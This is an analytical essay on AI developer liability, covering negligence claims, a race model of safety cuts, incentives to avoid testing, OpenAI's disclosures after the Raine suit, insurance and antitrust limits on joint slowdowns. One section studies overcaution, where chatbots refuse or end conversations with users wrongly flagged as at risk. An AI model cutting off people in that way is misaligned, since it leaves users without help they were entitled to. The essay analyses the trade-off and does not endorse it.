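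Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether releasing a model can itself be negligent. Weil argues that an injured person must identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and that current law does not count withholding the model as one. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already hold drug makers negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine*, for instance, OpenAI instead told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing. If Ramakrishnan is right, families can challenge the decision to launch a model even if they cannot name a missing test.

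### What a race does to caution

The $160 million cost of waiting depends on what competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus its safety level wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster.

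A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. Suppose there are n teams, nobody knows anyone's capability, and every team chooses the same safety level q, which is the probability that the winner avoids a disaster. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, which measures how much capability matters relative to safety. Winning in a rival's place is worth q × e to the team. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which gives q = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

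With µ and enmity e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If two teams have half as much enmity, they choose complete safety. Armstrong and his coauthors also found that if the two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, since teams that learn they are far apart in capability may compete less.

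The model doesn't include legal liability, but a liability payment can be added to its equation. If a team that caused a disaster also had to pay half of what success is worth, two teams at full enmity would choose a safety level of about 0.83, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 17 percent. Liability can therefore slow a race in principle, provided someone can still collect the payment after a disaster.

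The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts for AI companies. It has one prize and one winner, and safety never attracts customers. Real developers release many models and share the market, and a business customer may pay more for an agent that follows instructions. The model also assumes that developers can gain safety only by giving up speed, although a better automated test can improve both.

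In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind. Unsafe choices built up a private risk, capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early momentum, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind could all drive unsafe development, and that attitudes to risk alone did not explain it. A private risk works much like expected liability, so the result suggests that when a rival is close, raising damages may deter unsafe development less than a simple calculation of expected liability implies. However, executives may respond differently because they have lawyers and boards, which the participants lacked.

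### Reasons not to know

Documents that a plaintiff obtains in discovery can help a company prove that it took reasonable care, but they can also show that it knew about a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that companies therefore have a perverse incentive not to investigate their products, and that this incentive may be unusually strong in AI because no regulator requires the kind of testing that makers of other dangerous products must do.

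A developer's incentive to test a model depends on how well it can fix the faults it finds. In a hypothetical example, there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a fault that would cost the developer $100 million in compensation. Without testing, the developer's expected cost is $10 million. A $1 million test would reveal the fault, and fixing it would delay the launch at a cost of $30 million. If the fix always works, testing costs the developer $4 million on average, so it runs the test.

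Suppose instead that the fix works only half the time, the company cannot tell whether it has worked, and a jury would add $200 million in punitive damages because the company knew about the fault. Testing now costs $19 million on average. A purely self-interested company would skip the test, although running it would halve the expected harm to users. A company that seriously tried to fix the fault would have a good defense against punitive damages, but could not be sure a jury would accept it.

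A company can also run the test but limit what is written down or disclosed. Managers may tell staff to raise concerns by phone, or ask a lawyer to commission sensitive research so that the company can claim attorney-client privilege. But copying a lawyer on an ordinary business email does not make it confidential, and plaintiffs can generally still obtain the test results. The greater harm may be inside the company, because engineers who could act on a researcher's warning may never see it if it reaches only the lawyers.

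Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, describes a subtler version called "algorithmic defensive design". Developers of medical AI can design both the medical advice and the records on which their later liability will depend. A chatbot company could similarly keep detailed logs of every referral to a crisis line but delete the scores showing that its software had detected a danger.

There is little public evidence that a frontier lab has canceled a safety test because it might have to hand over the results in a lawsuit. This is only weak reassurance, because a lab's decision to avoid creating a record would be hard to detect from outside. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation instead reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure. That applies to a developer that acts on its test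 results, while the same records would hurt one that ignores them.

### What OpenAI disclosed while it was being sued

OpenAI's conduct after the Raine suit is some evidence against the view that liability only makes developers more guarded. On the day the parents sued, it published *Helping people when they need it most*, admitting that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because its software underestimated how serious a message was. Two months later, it released much more damaging figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, although the categories overlap.

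A plaintiff can use these figures to argue that OpenAI could foresee conversations like Adam Raine's, because so many were happening. The figures are weaker evidence of what the company knew when he died, since OpenAI published them six months later. They also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, as any product with that many users will reach many people who are already suicidal.

The comparisons between models may help plaintiffs more. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated tests, the updated model met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous GPT-5. A family could present the newer model as proof that a safer design was possible. OpenAI warned in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that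 it had chosen hard cases and that the error rates did not represent ordinary use, but a plaintiff's lawyer may quote the scores without the warning.

OpenAI disclosed all this anyway, and said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases. The lawsuit probably gave it more reason to disclose, because it needed to show the public that it was improving. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and it released the figures alongside good news about its latest model. The disclosure did not include the records that families want most, such as the messages about GPT-4o's launch date.

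### Later fixes as evidence

In California, plaintiffs in strict liability cases may use a company's later safety fixes as evidence, which could discourage a company from making them. The state's evidence code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, bars evidence of such fixes only when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct".

The exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it fell 500 feet into a canyon in 1964. He argued that its aluminum gear box had broken from metal fatigue. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer switched to a stronger iron, and the jury heard about the change before awarding him $700,000. The court upheld the award, reasoning that strict liability concerns the product, not the maker's fault. It also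 reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a defect in place and risk countless new suits just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

One judge dissented, pointing out that car makers change hundreds of parts each year for reasons of cost, efficiency or style, and that a jury might wrongly treat any change as an admission.

Both arguments are stronger for chatbots than for cars. OpenAI updates ChatGPT so often that nearly every plaintiff can point to a later version that behaves differently, and many of those differences are unrelated to safety. But an unrepaired chatbot can also harm new users every day. A fix that made OpenAI 10 percentage points more likely to lose each of 20 existing $10 million cases would cost the company $20 million on average, but it would save about $100 million if it also prevented ten new cases of that size.

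OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of being sued in California for strict liability, which fits the majority's reasoning. The rule still gives its lawyers a reason to describe safeguards as general improvements rather than link them to a death. The broader federal protection, which dates from 1997 according to vLex's *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, helps only somewhat, because a company facing suits in both systems has to prepare for the less protective one.

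### When caution also harms users

A suicidal user may have a legal claim if a chatbot encourages suicide, but a user who asks for help, receives a flat refusal and gets worse almost never does, because a lawyer could not easily call the refusal a defect. Liability therefore gives developers a stronger reason to avoid harmful answers than to provide helpful ones. A company might respond by ending every conversation that mentions suicide, even if some users would have accepted a referral to a crisis line or a friend.

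Detection errors make this worse. If 1,000 of a million users are at serious risk, software that identifies 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and 999 incorrectly. If the developer cuts off everyone it flags, more than half of those people will lose the conversation even though they were not at serious risk. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it must tolerate some false alarms to detect enough of the real cases.

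It is also hard to say what a safe reply is. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If a family sues, a developer that followed one psychiatrist's recommendation may find another testifying against it as an expert witness.

There is better evidence that overcaution is possible than that it is causing widespread harm. OpenAI measured how well ChatGPT's answers met its standards but did not follow distressed users to see whether a refusal made them worse. It has since tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize a danger that becomes clear only over time. In internal tests, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday chats with the summaries and without them. This suggests that a developer can watch for danger without making ordinary conversations noticeably worse, and that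 it has options besides ignoring suicidal users or refusing to talk to them.

Ramakrishnan takes the objection seriously and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many negligence claims early, so that developers are not deterred from releasing useful models. But he would keep a remedy for the family of someone who dies after a chatbot supplies dangerous information, if the developer failed to use readily available monitoring that would have detected the user's distress. The Raines accuse OpenAI, whose software flagged hundreds of their son's messages, of a similar failure.

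### Making it safer to look for problems

A safe harbor for testing would stop plaintiffs from using certain test results to seek punitive damages. In the example of the unreliable fix, removing the $200 million award would cut the average cost of testing from $19 million to $9 million. That is slightly less than the cost of not testing, so the company would run the test. But a company could also find a serious fault, release the model anyway and still rely on the protection. A safe harbor would work better if it covered only developers that reported the result to an outside body and made a documented attempt to fix the problem.

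Lawmakers could instead impose extra damages on a developer that fails to look for a harm and disclose it, or that does not hire independent investigators, as Ramakrishnan suggests. If the company in the example owed the additional $200 million for failing to test instead of for what it knew, skipping the test would cost it $30 million on average, and running it would cost $9 million. Ramakrishnan also suggests making officers and directors personally liable in some catastrophic cases. He doubts that any of these changes would be enough, because a developer would still pay for what it reveals about itself.

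Required disclosure gives companies less choice about what to reveal. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report their risks and safeguards, but it caps penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). That is less than 1 percent of what the eight-week delay would cost the company in the first example, so the law will work mainly if companies fear the publicity. The race model suggests that regulators should also be careful about what they publish, because news of a rival's safeguards is less likely to speed up a race than news that the rival is close behind.

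Whistleblower protection helps where a company has avoided writing things down, because employees can describe what they saw. Much of what the public knows about GPT-4o's hurried testing came from people who spoke anonymously. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but a researcher worried about a chatbot's effect on one lonely teenager may have to rely on older, general laws. Protection also does little if staff never ran the relevant test, because they have no results to report.

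### What insurers can and cannot do

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk before any harm occurs. Weil wants the required coverage to grow with a model's dangerous abilities, so that a company could not train or release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it. Those decisions would then also depend on the insurer, which would be more cautious than the developer.

In Shavell's model, compulsory full coverage leads a company to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful it is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, the company takes no care, because its premium stays the same and the insurer pays for everything. An insurer could check whether a lab had run a standard test of long conversations, but it would have more trouble judging whether managers had listened to a tester who thought the model felt slightly off.

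Insurance has sometimes made technology safer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, a common practice. But those insurers had a cheap, visible precaution to ask for, and no equivalent exists yet for sycophancy or deception. Weil and Arnold (2025) add that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, since a company that never has to pay for harm has nothing to insure. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, however, Geistfeld (2026) argues that very broad strict liability could raise total insurance costs so much that the people it protects end up worse off.

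Meanwhile, many insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), which cites The Information. An exclusion makes a company bear its own losses, which gives a rich developer more reason to be careful but does little to motivate one with few assets. It also leaves the developer's victims with less money to collect. Developers may also lose customers, because a hospital or bank that cannot insure an AI agent may refuse to buy it.

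For the largest risks, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined disaster occurred, the fund would pay out and the investors would lose their money. A developer with a worse safety record would presumably have to offer higher payments. But investors, like insurers, would have to judge a danger that has little history.

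### An outside decision or a joint one

A regulator with power over the launch date could compare the $160 million cost of a delay with the $400 million of harm and order the company to wait, even if s were no higher than 0.4. This would also work for a company too poor to pay damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent experts or officials the power to check. Like OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust, an outside authority might have to rely on the company for much of its information, and it could delay a useful model for too long. Shavell also noted that a company that only has to follow the rules does not pay for the harm that remains. Regulation and liability are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

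Competitors could also lower the cost of waiting by slowing down together. If $100 million of the $160 million loss in the first example comes from customers who leave for faster rivals, a joint delay would reduce the cost to $60 million. The company would then wait if courts made it pay more than 15 percent of the harm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the usual picture of a race, in which each side does best by speeding up no matter what the other does, is mistaken partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, one developer slowing down may also make the others more likely to slow down.

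US antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this made the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

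The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and four executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily made one. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, which may help the plaintiffs. If they prove an agreement, safety may be a poor defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and held that courts may not assume competition itself is harmful.

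Companies probably face less legal risk if they share test methods or report dangerous incidents to one another than if they agree on launch dates. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, although President Trump has rejected calls for regulation. Without either, the legally safest course is for each company to slow down separately and describe the decision as its own. OpenAI did this when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the suit, and Anthropic did it when it delayed training in November. But competitors can't rely on a decision that the other company could reverse the next day, so separate pauses reduce the disadvantage of waiting much less than a binding agreement would.
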